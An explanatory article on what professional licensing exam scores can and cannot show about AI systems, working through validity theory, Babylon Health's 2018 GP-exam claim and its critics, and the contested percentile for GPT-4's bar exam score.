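# Professional exam scores as evidence of what an AI system can do: how developers report them and what readers conclude

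## What a licensing exam score says about a person

Passing a licensing exam is one of the requirements a person must meet before the state lets them practise a profession such as medicine or law. Since 2018, several developers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems have announced that their systems passed such exams or outscored most of the people who sit them. Most of these systems are language models, programs that learn from very large collections of text and produce text in reply. Many readers have concluded that the systems can do a doctor's or a lawyer's work. Examiners designed the exams for people, and specialists in testing have spent decades working out which conclusions a person's score supports. Their concepts also apply to software, but some of the assumptions behind a human score do not.

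### What the exams are for

Licensing exists to keep people who would endanger clients or patients out of a profession. *Assessment for Licensing and Certification* (Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl, 2025) lists what a government agency usually requires before it grants a licence: education, supervised experience, and one or more exams that demonstrate minimum competence. It distinguishes licensing from certification, which is usually voluntary and marks a more advanced level of practice. An American doctor needs a state licence to practise, and may afterwards train further and sit a specialty board's exam to become, for example, a board-certified plastic surgeon.

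Two American exams come up repeatedly in claims about AI. Doctors take the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) in three steps. In recent years, law graduates in about 40 US jurisdictions have taken the Uniform Bar Exam (UBE), which consists of 200 multiple-choice questions, six half-hour essays and two 90-minute practical writing tasks. The UBE is scored out of 400, and the multiple-choice part counts for half of the total.

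Michael Kane (2009), then research director at the National Conference of Bar Examiners, which writes the UBE, describes each requirement for a licence as a screen against a different risk. The character check screens for a felony, a serious lie or a history of substance abuse, while the degree and the exam screen for gaps in knowledge, skill and judgement. Kane says none of them guarantees excellent work or predicts how well a given candidate will do. A lawyer who doesn't know contract law puts clients at risk, but knowing it isn't enough to make someone an effective lawyer. *Testing Basics*, a brief by the bar examiners' own staff, acknowledges the same about passing their exam.

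Kane explains in *The Role of Licensure Tests* why it is hard to assess candidates by watching them work. The National Board of Medical Examiners spent three years trying to develop a reliable assessment of medical students at the bedside. When two observers rated the same student, each in a different situation, they agreed no better than chance. People's performance varies a great deal even among similar tasks, so a fair assessment has to cover many tasks, which takes time and money and may put clients at risk. An exam is less realistic, but it can test every candidate on the same broad sample of small problems.

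### Pass marks, scaled scores and percentiles

A candidate's raw score is the number of points earned. One year's questions may be harder than another's, so examiners convert the raw score to a scaled score, which should represent the same level of performance on every version of the exam.

Kane acknowledges that the pass mark rests on a judgement about how good is good enough. Panels of practitioners can inform that judgement, but a mark set above what entry-level work requires would shut out capable people. Jurisdictions that use the UBE have recently set different pass marks between 260 and 270, so a candidate who scores 265 meets the standard for minimum competence in some of them but not in others.

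A percentile is the percentage of people in a stated group, called the reference group, who scored below a given score. Suppose 1,000 people sit a bar exam, 600 pass and 400 fail, and one candidate beats everyone who failed and 300 of those who passed. The candidate is at the 70th percentile of everyone who sat the exam, but at the 50th percentile of those who passed, the people about to become lawyers. Both figures are correct, so a percentile has no definite meaning unless its reference group is stated. A later section discusses an example, OpenAI's bar exam percentile for its model GPT-4. A percentile ranks a candidate's test score against other people's and doesn't measure how much of a job the candidate can do.

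### Kane's chain of inferences

Testing specialists define validity as the degree to which evidence supports a particular interpretation or use of a test score. Calling an exam "valid" is therefore incomplete without saying which interpretation or use is meant. A bar exam score may be good evidence that someone can spot a contract problem in a page of facts, but no evidence that they will keep honest accounts of clients' money.

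In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, Kane proposes checking an interpretation of a score by writing it out as an argument that includes every inference and assumption between the test answers and the final claim. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a practical guide to the method, names four inferences: scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and implications. It recommends focusing on whichever assumption looks most doubtful.

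Take a law graduate who sits the UBE in a state with a pass mark of 270 and comes away with 280.

To score a graduate's multiple-choice answers, examiners agree in advance on one clearly best option for each question. Essay graders work from a model answer and practise together on sample scripts until their marks agree.

Generalisation is the step from the score to knowledge of the field. The graduate answered a few hundred questions at most, out of the many thousands that examiners could have written. A reader who takes 280 as a level of legal knowledge assumes that another fair sample of questions would have produced nearly the same score. Examiners can test this assumption, for instance by comparing candidates' morning and afternoon results on the multiple-choice section. Kane reports that these are strongly related. The reader also assumes that the graduate had not seen the exam paper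 beforehand.

Extrapolation is the inference from knowledge to performance in practice. The exam presented a tidy set of facts and asked for the best of four options, but a real client may arrive with half the documents missing and want to stay on good terms with the landlord she is suing. Exam writers try to narrow this gap by testing a critical decision from a longer activity. For example, a trial can last weeks, but a question about how to respond to a prosecutor takes a minute. Even when they do this well, some of the gap remains because the exam doesn't test patience, honesty or negotiating skill.

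Implications cover the state's decision to admit the graduate to practice, which relies on the exam together with the degree and the character check. The exam contributes most to that decision when the score is low. Kane holds that a low scorer probably lacks something essential, but he does not claim that someone with 300 will serve clients better than someone with 280. He generally advises keeping claims modest, since each further claim needs further evidence.

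### How well scores predict human practice

Extrapolation is the hardest of these inferences to check. Kane gives two reasons. The first is that there is no agreed measure of good practice across a whole profession. The second is that people who fail do not get to practise, so nobody can make the most important comparison, between those who passed and those who failed. Researchers can instead compare higher and lower scorers among people who already hold a licence.

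In medicine, researchers have found a small, fairly consistent relationship between exam scores and later performance. Norcini and colleagues studied graduates of foreign medical schools in *The relationship between licensing examination performance and the outcomes of care* (2014), and found higher mortality among the patients of those who had scored worse on the USMLE about a decade earlier. *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance* linked exam records to disciplinary ones and found that poor performance at two postgraduate exams predicted sanctions. A larger American study followed, covering nearly 200,000 hospitalisations in Pennsylvania. USMLE's *New Study* (2023) presented it as further support for the exam.

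Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025), in *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, reanalysed those Pennsylvania records with a method that separates differences between doctors from differences between hospitals. Their sample held 150,907 patients with heart attack, heart failure, pneumonia, chronic lung disease or stroke, treated by 1,744 doctors in 170 hospitals. After adjusting for factors including the patients' age and other illnesses, they found that the odds of a patient dying in hospital were 6% lower (95% confidence interval 1% to 11%) for each standard deviation (a common measure of spread) by which the doctor's average score was higher. About 27 in every 1,000 of these patients died, so the difference amounts to one or two deaths per 1,000. Doctors accounted for about 5% of the variation in the likelihood of death, and hospitals for 12%.

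The researchers think, plausibly, that the true relationship is stronger, because the lowest scorers never got a licence and so are missing from the data. But the study came out of the National Board of Medical Examiners, which governs access to the USMLE data. In the same model, having trained abroad was associated with 17% lower odds of a patient's death, a bigger difference than that associated with one standard deviation of exam score.

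Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024), in *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores*, studied certification exam scores. They followed 6,898 newly trained hospital doctors through 455,120 hospitalisations of older patients, and compared doctors within the same hospital. Patients of doctors in the top quarter of exam scores were 8% less likely to die within seven days than patients of those in the bottom quarter. About 3.5% of patients died within seven days, so the difference is about three deaths per 1,000. Supervisors' ratings of the same doctors at the end of their training had no detectable relationship with any outcome.

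A follow-up drew more criticism. The American Board of Internal Medicine, which runs that exam, announced a similar 8% difference among more than 4,000 hospital doctors who took its newer open-book assessment (ABIM, 2025). Sensible Medicine's *Marketing Disguised as Science Embarrasses Everyone Involved* objected that the patient outcomes dated from the two years before the doctors took the test, that only volunteers took part, that other reasonable analyses might have found nothing, and that three of the authors worked for the board. The last three objections stand. The objection about timing would defeat a claim that taking the assessment improves care, but it does less to weaken the claim that a score indicates something about how a doctor practises, provided that a doctor's knowledge changes slowly.

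The critique also reports that, compared with doctors who scored in the bottom quarter, those in the top quarter had 4.1 fewer deaths per 1,000 hospitalisations, those in the next quarter 3.8 fewer, and those in the third 3.9 fewer. Nearly all of the difference was between the bottom quarter and everyone else. This is roughly what one would expect if doctors need a certain level of knowledge but knowledge beyond it adds little, and it gives no reason to read a very high score as a sign of very good care.

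The evidence for law is thinner. Researchers in Nevada asked supervisors, peers and judges to rate 524 lawyers on 26 skills, from 1 to 5. The lawyers had joined the state bar after taking its exam between 2014 and early 2020. Those who had passed at the first attempt received ratings about 5% higher from supervisors, or a quarter of a point, and 6% higher from judges, but only the supervisors' difference was statistically significant. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 2% higher ratings from supervisors, 4% from judges and no change from peers. Nevada Lawyer (2023), the state bar's magazine, called the relationship between multiple-choice scores and ratings "negligible, although positive" and concluded that the profession had been mistaken to rely on the exam. In May 2025 the state's supreme court approved a replacement that includes supervised work with clients (Weatherford,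 2025, *Nevada's New Bar Exam Trades Rote Memorization for Real-World Lawyering*).

The magazine's conclusion goes further than the data allow. Everyone in the sample had eventually passed, just over a third of the lawyers invited took part, and those who did chose their own raters. Ratings may also be a poor measure of performance. The review *USMLE step 1 and step 2 CK as indicators of resident performance* found the same pattern in family medicine, where USMLE scores correlated with later exam scores but not with supervisors' ratings. Exam scores can be related to more than other exam scores, though. Where Gray and colleagues had data on deaths, exam scores were associated with them and ratings were not. Law has no outcome as clear as death, so it remains an open question whether exam scores predict how well lawyers perform.

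### The same chain with a language model

Now put a language model in the graduate's seat and give it the same 280.

Scoring is the part that changes least when an AI system takes the exam, since an answer key works for any test-taker. Essays need more care because graders learned their standard on human scripts. A developer can also run a model several times under different instructions and publish the best result, while a graduate has one sitting. A reader therefore needs to know who marked the answers and how many attempts there were.

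Generalisation is less secure, because a model's training data may include the test questions or close copies of them, a problem known as contamination. *What is the right way of assessing AI?*, by the school-assessment company No More Marking, compares this to a candidate reading the paper the night before, which makes the score worthless. Contamination can have the same effect even if no one meant to cheat. Two hundred questions are useful only as a sample of everything the examiners might have asked, and a model trained on those questions may do well on them and worse on the rest. But one leaked question in 200 hardly matters, and a model trained on old papers is much like a student who has practised on them. Using questions written after the model's training ended removes most of the concern.

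Even when the questions are new, memory plays a different part for a model than for a person. People can memorise only so much, so a graduate who answers well across a dozen fields has probably understood some principles and applied them. A model that can draw on a vast body of text may get much further by recall. Roschelle, in *Stop Judging AI Using Human Exams*, compares early ChatGPT to a housepainter who had taught himself physics from encyclopaedias and whose knowledge was "a mile wide but only an inch deep". The essay's picture of language models as machines for word sequences is a poor guide to the systems of 2026, but its argument about test design has lasted better. Test-makers try out questions on people and keep those that separate stronger candidates from weaker ones, but the same questions may not separate stronger models from weaker ones.

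An exam built this way leaves out whatever nearly every human candidate can do, which also affects what can be extrapolated from a score. Kane describes designers deliberately passing over routine parts of the job, such as scheduling and record keeping. This is harmless for the graduate, because someone who can work through a hard question of evidence will presumably notice that two letters in the file concern different clients. But a model's skills can be uneven in ways a person's seldom are, and tasks that are easy for people may be difficult for a model, as a later section shows. The exam was not designed to detect a candidate who can answer the hard question but would not notice that the letters concern different clients.

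Extrapolation also depends on the rest of the graduate's record. The graduate who scored 280 has completed years of coursework under many teachers, including projects far longer than any exam, and a doctor has completed years of supervised work with patients. A model has no such record. The mortality studies cannot make up for this, because they compare licensed doctors with one another. Doctors with high scores may also be more diligent or careful, and those traits may be what helps their patients. A figure like 6% lower odds per standard deviation describes licensed doctors and cannot be applied to other test-takers.

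A model is easier to test on real work than a person is. Examiners settled for exams because watching people work is slow, expensive and risky for clients. A hospital can run a model on thousands of past cases without putting patients at risk. It can also run models that failed the exam on the same cases, a comparison Kane said nobody could make for people. No More Marking would go straight to a probation period on the job, which it considers direct enough to avoid complex questions about validation. The bedside experiment suggests that this is too optimistic. Somebody still has to choose representative cases and decide what counts as good work.

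A state grants the graduate a general licence and can later revoke it. Decisions about a model are narrower and more varied. A law firm may let it draft contracts that a lawyer will check, and a patient may ask it late at night whether a pain can wait until morning. The same 280, or a medical score of the same standing, is better evidence for relying on the model to draft the contracts than to answer the patient. In *Validating Claims About AI*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) argue that validity depends on what someone claims about a model as well as on the test. They accept a high score on GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions, as evidence that a model can answer multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, but find that it largely fails to support a claim of general graduate-level reasoning.

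### Calibrated trust

Most people who read about an AI system's exam score have to decide how much to rely on the system for a particular task, not whether to license it. Calibrated trust means relying on the system according to how often it is right on that task. Overtrust means relying on it more than that record warrants, and undertrust means relying on it less.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers 97 of 100 exam questions correctly but gives sound advice to only 70 of 100 people who describe a legal problem in their own words. Someone who signs a settlement on its advice alone, because of its exam score, trusts it too much. Now suppose that the model is right about drug interactions 99 times in 100, and that a doctor who is right 90 times in 100 ignores its warnings after reading about a chatbot's blunder. The doctor trusts it too little, and a patient may be harmed as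 a result. Calibrated trust therefore depends on how reliable the system is at each task, rather than being moderate caution about everything. The same person can have good reason to rely on a system heavily for one job and hardly at all for another, and to reconsider both when the developer replaces the model with a new version.

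## Babylon Health's claim to have matched doctors on the GP exam, 2018

Babylon Health was a London company that sold video appointments with doctors through a smartphone app. The app's symptom checker was a chatbot that asked about a person's symptoms, listed possible causes and suggested where to go for care. From November 2017 the company also ran GP at Hand, an app-based general practice within the National Health Service (NHS). In June 2018 Babylon announced that a new version of its software had scored 81% on questions from the exam for British general practitioners (GPs), against an average pass mark of 72%. Babylon described the software's health advice as "on-par with practising clinicians" in its press release, which Scientific Computing World reproduced in *Babylon AI achieves equivalent accuracy with human doctors*.

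*A comparative study of artificial intelligence and human doctors* (Razzaki, Baker and colleagues, 2018), the paper behind the announcement, describes a network in which medical experts linked risk factors to diseases and diseases to symptoms, and estimated how likely each disease was to cause each symptom. The software, which was not a language model, combined these estimates with how common each disease was. Saurabh Johri, Babylon's chief scientist, gave an example in Undark's *Medical Advice From a Bot* (2019): vomiting, fever and diarrhoea are less likely to mean malaria in London than in Rwanda. The software worked out which diseases best explained a user's symptoms and chose further questions to narrow them down. To decide how urgently someone needed care (triage), it weighed the harm that each possible disease could do under six recommendations, from self-care to calling an ambulance.

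### Where the 81% came from

Wakeford's *MRCGP Statistics 2016 17 annual report on AKT and CSA Assessments* describes the three parts of the exam for Membership of the Royal College of General Practitioners (MRCGP). Trainees take a knowledge test of 200 questions and a clinical skills test of 13 ten-minute consultations with role players, and supervisors assess them at work throughout their training.

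The College does not publish past papers. Babylon said in a footnote, printed in BioSpectrum India's *Babylon AI Achieves Equivalent Accuracy with Human Doctors* (2018), that it had used example questions from the College and other public sources. Razzaki and colleagues took 15 knowledge-test cases from the College's online self-test and adapted 36 clinical skills cases from two revision books. They included only questions about diagnosis, not those about treating or managing the patient.

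An answer counted as correct if the right condition was among the first three the software listed. The software got 13 of the 15 knowledge cases (86.7%) and 27 of the 36 clinical skills cases (75.0%). Those two percentages average 80.8%, which is apparently the announced 81%. Counting all 51 cases equally gives 40 correct, or 78%. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval around 78% runs from about 65% to 88%, so the software's true rate on such questions could have been below 72%.

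Razzaki and colleagues also scored the software and three doctors on 30 cases from an earlier study of symptom checkers. The right condition was among the software's first three answers in 97% of cases and among the doctors' first three in 90%. But when only the first answer counted, the software scored 70%, below the doctors' 75%. The paper has no first-answer score for the exam questions.

A trainee also needs more than diagnostic skill to pass. In the clinical skills test of 2016–17, examiners criticised the management plan in 22% of the cases seen by UK graduates who failed, and the diagnosis in 12%. Doctors' scores on the knowledge and clinical skills tests had a correlation of 0.51, so even in people, one score only moderately predicts the other.

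Razzaki and colleagues accept that their results do not show the software could pass the full exam. Ali Parsa, Babylon's founder and chief executive, was less careful, saying in Digital Health News' *Babylon Health says AI abilities ‘on par with human doctors’* (2018) that the software had passed "with flying colours" on its first attempt, which he called incredible.

### Comparing a score with a pass mark

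A pass mark is a minimum, and most candidates score above it. Wakeford reports that candidates passed on 73% of attempts at the knowledge test in 2016–17, and on 78% of attempts at the clinical skills test. The average score on the knowledge test was about 10 marks above the pass mark, out of 200. The average score for first attempts at the clinical skills test was also about 10 marks above the pass mark, out of 117.

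If the pass mark was 72% on both tests, those margins put the average candidate at roughly 77% on the first and 80% on the second. Babylon would then have beaten the average trainee by one to four points, compared with nine points over the pass mark. Even this comparison is loose, because the trainees answered different questions and had to do more than diagnose. It is also unclear which test the 72% referred to, since Babylon's footnote gives it as the average pass mark for the clinical skills test, while Razzaki and colleagues give it as the average for the entire exam.

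The press release called 72% the average pass mark "for real-life doctors", and several journalists mistook it for doctors' average score. Pulse, a magazine for GPs, gave 72% as "the average mark for real-life doctors" in *Babylon claims its in-app clinical advice is ‘on par’ with GPs*. MedCity News made the same mistake, and a caption in the South China Morning Post reported Babylon as saying that its chatbot performed better, on average, than human GPs on the trainees' exams.

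### A Chinese system that sat the real exam

Ten months before Babylon's announcement, a system built by Tsinghua University and the Chinese company iFlytek had taken a real licensing exam. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2018) report in *Master clinical medical knowledge at certificated-doctor-level with deep learning model* that China's health commission admitted it as a special examinee to the written part of the 2017 national medical licensing exam. It scored 456 out of 600, with a pass mark of 360, and the exam authority placed it above 96.3% of human examinees. The team also compared the exam questions with those used in training and found very few with closely similar wording.

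This is a much stronger claim about an exam than Babylon's. The questions were the real ones, the exam authority reported the result, and the percentile has a stated reference group. Wu and colleagues also tested the system on 5,000 patient records covering 50 diseases, which is closer to real work. It named the recorded disease in 92% of them, about as often as four clinicians did, and did better than the clinicians' average after training on 10,000 more records. But somebody had already questioned these patients and written up their histories, so the test left out much of the consultation. AI systems have since scored higher on the written exam's questions. In *Comparative performance of DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 on China’s National Medical Licensing Examination*, two general-purpose language models averaged about 91% on past questions, against the earlier system's 76%.

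### Seven doctors and 100 vignettes

Babylon's second test did compare its software with doctors. Independent practitioners wrote 100 vignettes, short descriptions of invented patients, each built around one condition. GPs, some of whom worked for Babylon, played the patients. Babylon hired seven other GPs for the experiment, and each saw between 47 and 78 of the cases. The software was tested on all 100. These seven had to choose their diagnoses from the software's list of conditions, so that judges could not tell whose answers they were reading.

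The software's list of possible diagnoses included the right condition in 80% of cases. The seven doctors averaged 84%, ranging from 64% to 94%, and six of them did better than the software. Yet Reuters' *Feeling sick and poorly?* (2018) opened with Babylon's claim that its technology had "outperformed most physicians". A longer list is more likely to contain the right answer, so Razzaki and colleagues also measured what share of the listed conditions was correct. On that measure the software scored 44.4%, slightly above the doctors' average of 43.6%, and beat five of the seven.

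Babylon also announced that the software was 98% accurate on the most common conditions, while the doctors ranged from 52% to 99%. These figures came from the same consultations, weighted by how often each disease occurs, so a few cases count for most of the score. The weighting lowered one doctor's score from 81% to 52%, mainly because of a single missed diagnosis of a very common disease.

Babylon's announced safety score was 97%, compared with 93.1% for the doctors. This was the share of triage recommendations that were at least as urgent as the minimum set by an independent judge. Software that sent everyone to hospital would score well on this measure. Babylon's software did not get its score that way, since its advice was within the judge's acceptable range in 90.0% of cases, almost the same as the doctors' 90.5%.

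### Coiera's review and the Lancet letter

Within days, Enrico Coiera, a professor of medical informatics at Macquarie University in Australia, published a detailed criticism in *Paper Review* (Coiera, 2018). He objected that Babylon had tested its software only on conditions it already covered, which did not include skin conditions, pregnancy-related conditions or children's illnesses. Razzaki and colleagues had also removed cases outside the software's scope from the 30 borrowed vignettes, while doctors could not drop the cases they found hard. Johri replied, in a statement to MobiHealthNews, that the software covered most conditions seen in British general practice. That is a fair description of its range, but a GP also has to deal with patients who have other conditions, and patients may not know whether the software covers theirs. Coiera's objection therefore seriously weakens a general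 claim that the software matched doctors.

Coiera went too far in comparing the test to reporting results on the data used to develop the software. Razzaki and colleagues kept the test vignettes separate from those used in development, and Johri repeated that the test vignettes were new to the software.

Coiera also criticised the use of a single independent judge, supplemented by Babylon's own doctors. The small number of judges is a more serious problem than who employed them, because they disagreed widely. The independent judge rated 83% of the software's lists of diagnoses as acceptable or better, within the doctors' range of 78% to 98%. One of Babylon's GPs, who showed no sign of favouring the company's product, accepted only 52% of the software's lists, compared with 77% to 94% of the doctors' lists.

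The paper contained no statistical test of whether the differences could be due to chance. Coiera pointed out that without the weakest performer, Doctor B, the remaining doctors beat the software on every measure of diagnosis. This is correct, though the gap on one measure is only 0.3 percentage points. Babylon answered that Doctor B was a registered doctor who regularly saw patients, which is a good reason not to exclude someone after seeing the results. But a ranking that reverses when one doctor is removed is weak evidence of how the software compares with doctors.

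*A Comparison of Artificial Intelligence and Human Doctors* (Baker, Perov and colleagues, 2020), a later peer-reviewed version by Babylon's staff, added confidence intervals. The interval for the doctors' average rate of including the right diagnosis ran from 75.6% to 92.3%. The software's 80% falls within that range, so the software may have been as good as the average doctor or about 12 percentage points worse. The test was too small to establish that they were equal.

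In November 2018 Fraser, Coiera and Wong criticised Babylon's claim in a letter to The Lancet, *Safety of patient-facing digital symptom checkers* (2018). According to Digital Health News' *Review says Babylon’s AI claims lack ‘convincing evidence’* (2018), they found no convincing evidence that the software could outperform doctors in any realistic situation, and warned that it "might perform significantly worse". One of their reasons was that doctors had entered the data. A GP playing a patient knows which details matter and how to describe them, but a worried member of the public may not. They also praised Babylon for publishing its methods and suggested that the software might be better than the average symptom checker.

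Johri replied that Babylon had never meant to claim that its system was better than doctors in natural settings, and that a larger, real-world study was under way. The June press release did say "on-par", but the possibility that the software was significantly worse than doctors counts against that claim too.

### The Royal College's response

The Royal College of General Practitioners responded as soon as Babylon made its announcement. HTN's *Apps and algorithms may ‘support but will never replace’ GPs, says RCGP* (2018) published the full statement by Martin Marshall, the College's vice chair. Marshall made two sound points about the evidence. Revision materials may not represent the range and standard of the real questions, and the real exam also tests decision-making and communication. Mobasher Butt, Babylon's medical director, answered that the questions had exactly the same format as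 the exam, but that does not show they were as hard or as varied.

Other parts of Marshall's statement did not depend on the evidence, and Marshall could have made them even if the software had scored 100% on the real exam. Marshall said that "computers are computers", that GPs are highly trained professionals, that "the two can't be compared", and that no app or algorithm "will be able to do what a GP does". People and software can be compared on any task that both can attempt, and the useful question is whether the comparison is fair. Marshall did name parts of a GP's work that a better test could include, such as handling risk and weighing a patient's other illnesses and medicines. In a BBC interview, Helen Stokes-Lampard, who chaired the College, more usefully asked for independently verified and peer-reviewed research.

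Butt denied that Babylon had ever claimed an app could do everything a GP does, and accused the College of defending a "financially self-interested status quo". The College was already in dispute with Babylon over GP at Hand, accusing the service of taking the easier patients and leaving the complex ones to other practices. Babylon had a product to sell, but neither side's motives affect what can be concluded from the 51 questions.

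### What became of the product and the company

Babylon had not yet released the version that scored 81% when it announced the result, so people who opened the app after reading the news were using different software. An anonymous NHS consultant, posting as Dr Murphy, shared videos of the chatbot reaching questionable conclusions, including one about chest pain. Such videos can reveal dangerous failures that are not visible in an average score, although they cannot show how often the chatbot went wrong. For regulatory reasons, Babylon described the service as providing information, not diagnosis.

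Finnikin, a GP and researcher, complained in *Babylon's 'chatbot' claims were no more than clever PR* that Babylon had laid out its paper to look like a journal article. The company promised a more extensive, peer-reviewed study later in 2018. The version by Baker and colleagues appeared in November 2020 and reported the same June 2018 experiment, without the exam questions. Eight of its nine authors were current or former Babylon employees. Baker and colleagues called for further studies in real clinics.

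Babylon listed on the New York Stock Exchange in October 2021 at a valuation of about $4.2 billion. In 2022 Parsa said the company lost money on every NHS member, because members used the service several times more often than its funding allowed for. In August 2023 Babylon's American business filed for bankruptcy, and its British business collapsed soon afterwards. eMed bought the British operations and kept GP at Hand running. Babylon's financial failure is not evidence about the accuracy of its software.

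## GPT-4's bar exam percentile and what it said about legal work

Babylon had tried its software on a small part of the exam for British GPs. In March 2023 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a language model called GPT-4 and reported its score on an entire licensing exam. The abstract of OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says that the model passed a simulated bar exam "with a score around the top 10% of test takers". In the same sentence, OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-4 is "less capable than humans in many real-world scenarios". GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, had scored in the bottom 10% on the same exam.

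The percentile became one of the most widely repeated claims about the new model. The underlying score is fairly well supported, but the comparison with other test-takers is not.

### OpenAI's table of exams

The bar exam was the first of 34 rows in a table of exams and programming contests. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400, which OpenAI put at about the 90th percentile, and GPT-3.5 scored 213, at about the 10th. The table also showed that a high rank on one test was a poor guide to GPT-4's rank on others. It reached about the 88th percentile on the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and about the 99th on the verbal part of the GRE, a test for entry to graduate study. On a high-school exam in English literature it was somewhere between the 8th and the 22nd percentile, and in programming contests on the website Codeforces it was below the 5th.

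OpenAI also warned that GPT-4 makes reasoning errors and "hallucinates" (invents) facts. It advised great care in high-stakes uses, and suggested having a person review the output or avoiding such uses.

OpenAI gave no source for GPT-4's bar exam percentile. For *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024), Eric Martínez, a doctoral student at MIT with a law degree, checked the references OpenAI lists for its percentiles and found nothing about the Uniform Bar Exam (UBE) in any of them. The bar examiners don't publish UBE percentiles.

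### How GPT-4 got its 297 points

OpenAI left the bar exam to outside collaborators, who published a draft of their paper on the day of GPT-4's release. The final version is *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024). Daniel Martin Katz and Michael Bommarito are law professors, and their two co-authors worked for Casetext, a legal software company.

For the multiple-choice part, "GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam" used an official practice exam of questions from past bar exams. GPT-4 took it 18 times, under different instructions and settings, and answered an average of 75.7% of the questions correctly, compared with 68% among students on the bar examiners' study platform. It did best in contracts (88%) and worst in civil procedure (61%), and it scored below the student average in torts and constitutional law.

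The six essays and two practical writing tasks came from the July 2022 exam. Two of the paper's authors, a law professor and a practising attorney, marked the answers out of six.

| Part of the exam | GPT-4's result | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 75.7% correct | 157 of 200 |
| Six essays | average mark 4.2 out of 6 | 84 of 120 |
| Two practical writing tasks | average mark 4.2 out of 6 | 56 of 80 |
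| Total | | 297 of 400 |

OpenAI's figure of 298 is one point higher, which makes no practical difference.

The points for the written parts match a simple proportion: 4.2 is 70% of 6, 84 is 70% of 120, and 56 is 70% of 80. Real examiners instead rescale the written marks to match the average and spread of the multiple-choice scores, so a mark of 4.2 has no fixed value in points.

The marking also departed from official practice. The two authors did not report using a detailed guide to each question or practising on sample scripts, as bar exam graders do. They compared GPT-4's answers with "representative good answers", real candidates' scripts that Maryland's bar examiners publish as examples of success. Maryland describes these scripts as neither average nor necessarily perfect, and Martínez points out that outsiders don't know what marks they received. An answer that looks as good as one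 of them could therefore be worth a 4 or a 5. The authors also knew they were marking a machine's work, though they sent samples to other lawyers, who gave marks at least as high.

GPT-4 also had help with the essays. Katz and colleagues found that it wrote more detailed answers when it received each essay's sub-questions separately, so they entered the sub-questions one at a time, lightly reworded as full sentences. A human candidate gets the whole question at once and has to divide up the time.

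Casetext had a commercial interest in the result. Above the Law (2023), a legal news site, reported that the company revealed in the same announcement that CoCounsel, its assistant for lawyers, ran on GPT-4. Thomson Reuters bought Casetext in August 2023 for $650 million, according to e-Discovery Team's *Bar Battle of the Bots* (2025). This interest is a good reason to want graders from outside the project, though it doesn't show that the marks were too generous.

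Still, the claim that GPT-4 passed is secure. With 157 points from multiple choice, it needed 113 more to reach 270, the most common pass mark. By the same simple proportion, that required an average written mark of about 3.4 out of 6, well below the 4.2 it received. Katz told the Chicago-Kent law school's news page that the multiple-choice score left a lot of room for error in the written sections, according to Molander in *Just the Beginning*. Martínez agrees that the essay marks would have to be wildly wrong to turn the pass into a fail. He also repeated the multiple-choice test 50 times and got 75.6%, almost exactly the original figure.

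Martínez then varied the instructions more widely. When he only asked GPT-4 to answer each multiple-choice question, it got 70.9% right, worth about 150 points. When he also told it what kind of exam it was taking and included worked examples, it got 79.5%, worth about 164. Changing the prompt alone therefore raised the score by about 14 points. Someone who types a bare question into a chatbot would probably get results closer to the lower figure.

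### One score and four percentiles

In their draft, Katz and colleagues mentioned a percentile only in a footnote, where they used a chart "from a recent exam administration" to put GPT-4's score near the 90th percentile. Illinois used to publish such charts for its own bar exam, which was similar to the UBE, and Martínez found that the February 2019 chart fits their estimate. That chart puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile, while the July 2018 chart puts the same score at the 70th.

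Martínez compared GPT-4's score of 298 with the scores of four groups. The written column combines the essays and practical tasks, on which GPT-4 scored 140 out of 200.

| Reference group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| February test-takers, Illinois | about 90th | about 95th | about 69th |
| July test-takers, Illinois | about 68th | about 86th | about 48th |
| First-time test-takers | about 62nd | about 79th | about 42nd |
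| First-time test-takers who passed | about 45th | about 69th | about 15th |

February's test-takers tend to score lower than July's because many of them have already failed the exam. Most law graduates finish in the spring and sit the exam in July, and those who fail can try again the following February. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 test-takers were repeating the exam. In February 2023, 62% of first-time takers in the state passed, compared with 35% of repeaters. The median score on the February 2019 chart was about 264, below the usual pass mark, while the median on the July chart was about 282.

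No chart exists for first-timers, so Martínez estimated the last two rows. The bar examiners report that first-timers average 143.8 on the multiple-choice part. They scale the written part to match, which makes the average total 287.6. Martínez then assumed that scores follow a bell curve and worked out its spread from New York's pass mark and its first-time pass rate. If *x* is the pass mark, *μ* the average score and *z* the number of standard deviations between them, the standard deviation is

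σ = (*x* − *μ*) / *z*

The standard deviation is roughly 35 points. GPT-4's score of 298 is about 10 points, or 0.3 standard deviations, above the average. If scores follow a bell curve, about 62% of test-takers score below 298.

About 31% of first-timers scored below 270 and failed, so 69 of every 100 passed. GPT-4 outscored 62 of every 100 first-timers. Subtracting the 31 who failed leaves 31 of the 69 who passed, or 45%. Martínez's abstract and much of the coverage give about the 48th percentile instead, but in his own table that figure is for a score of 300. GPT-4 scored 298, so the 45th percentile is the better estimate.

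The 15th-percentile figure for the written parts is less reliable. Martínez calculated it by excluding everyone who scored below 135 on those parts, as though they had all failed the exam. Some of them passed, because a strong multiple-choice score can make up for weak essays. Among everyone who passed, GPT-4's writing would rank somewhat higher than the 15th percentile.

It also depends on marks that Martínez himself distrusts. He calculates that if GPT-4 deserved nine points fewer for its writing, its written percentile would fall from the 48th to the 31st among July's test-takers, and from the 42nd to the 24th among first-timers. The original marking appears to have converted marks to points by simple proportion, which would make nine points only about a quarter of a mark on the six-point scale. Two graders could easily differ by that much, so the written percentiles can't support a confident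 conclusion in either direction.

The right row depends on the claim. First-timers are a sensible group for comparing GPT-4 with new law graduates, and those who passed are better for comparing it with new lawyers. None of the groups represents experienced lawyers, although some candidates already practise in another state or country. February's test-takers are hard to justify for either comparison, and a reader who sees only "test takers" can't tell that they were the group used.

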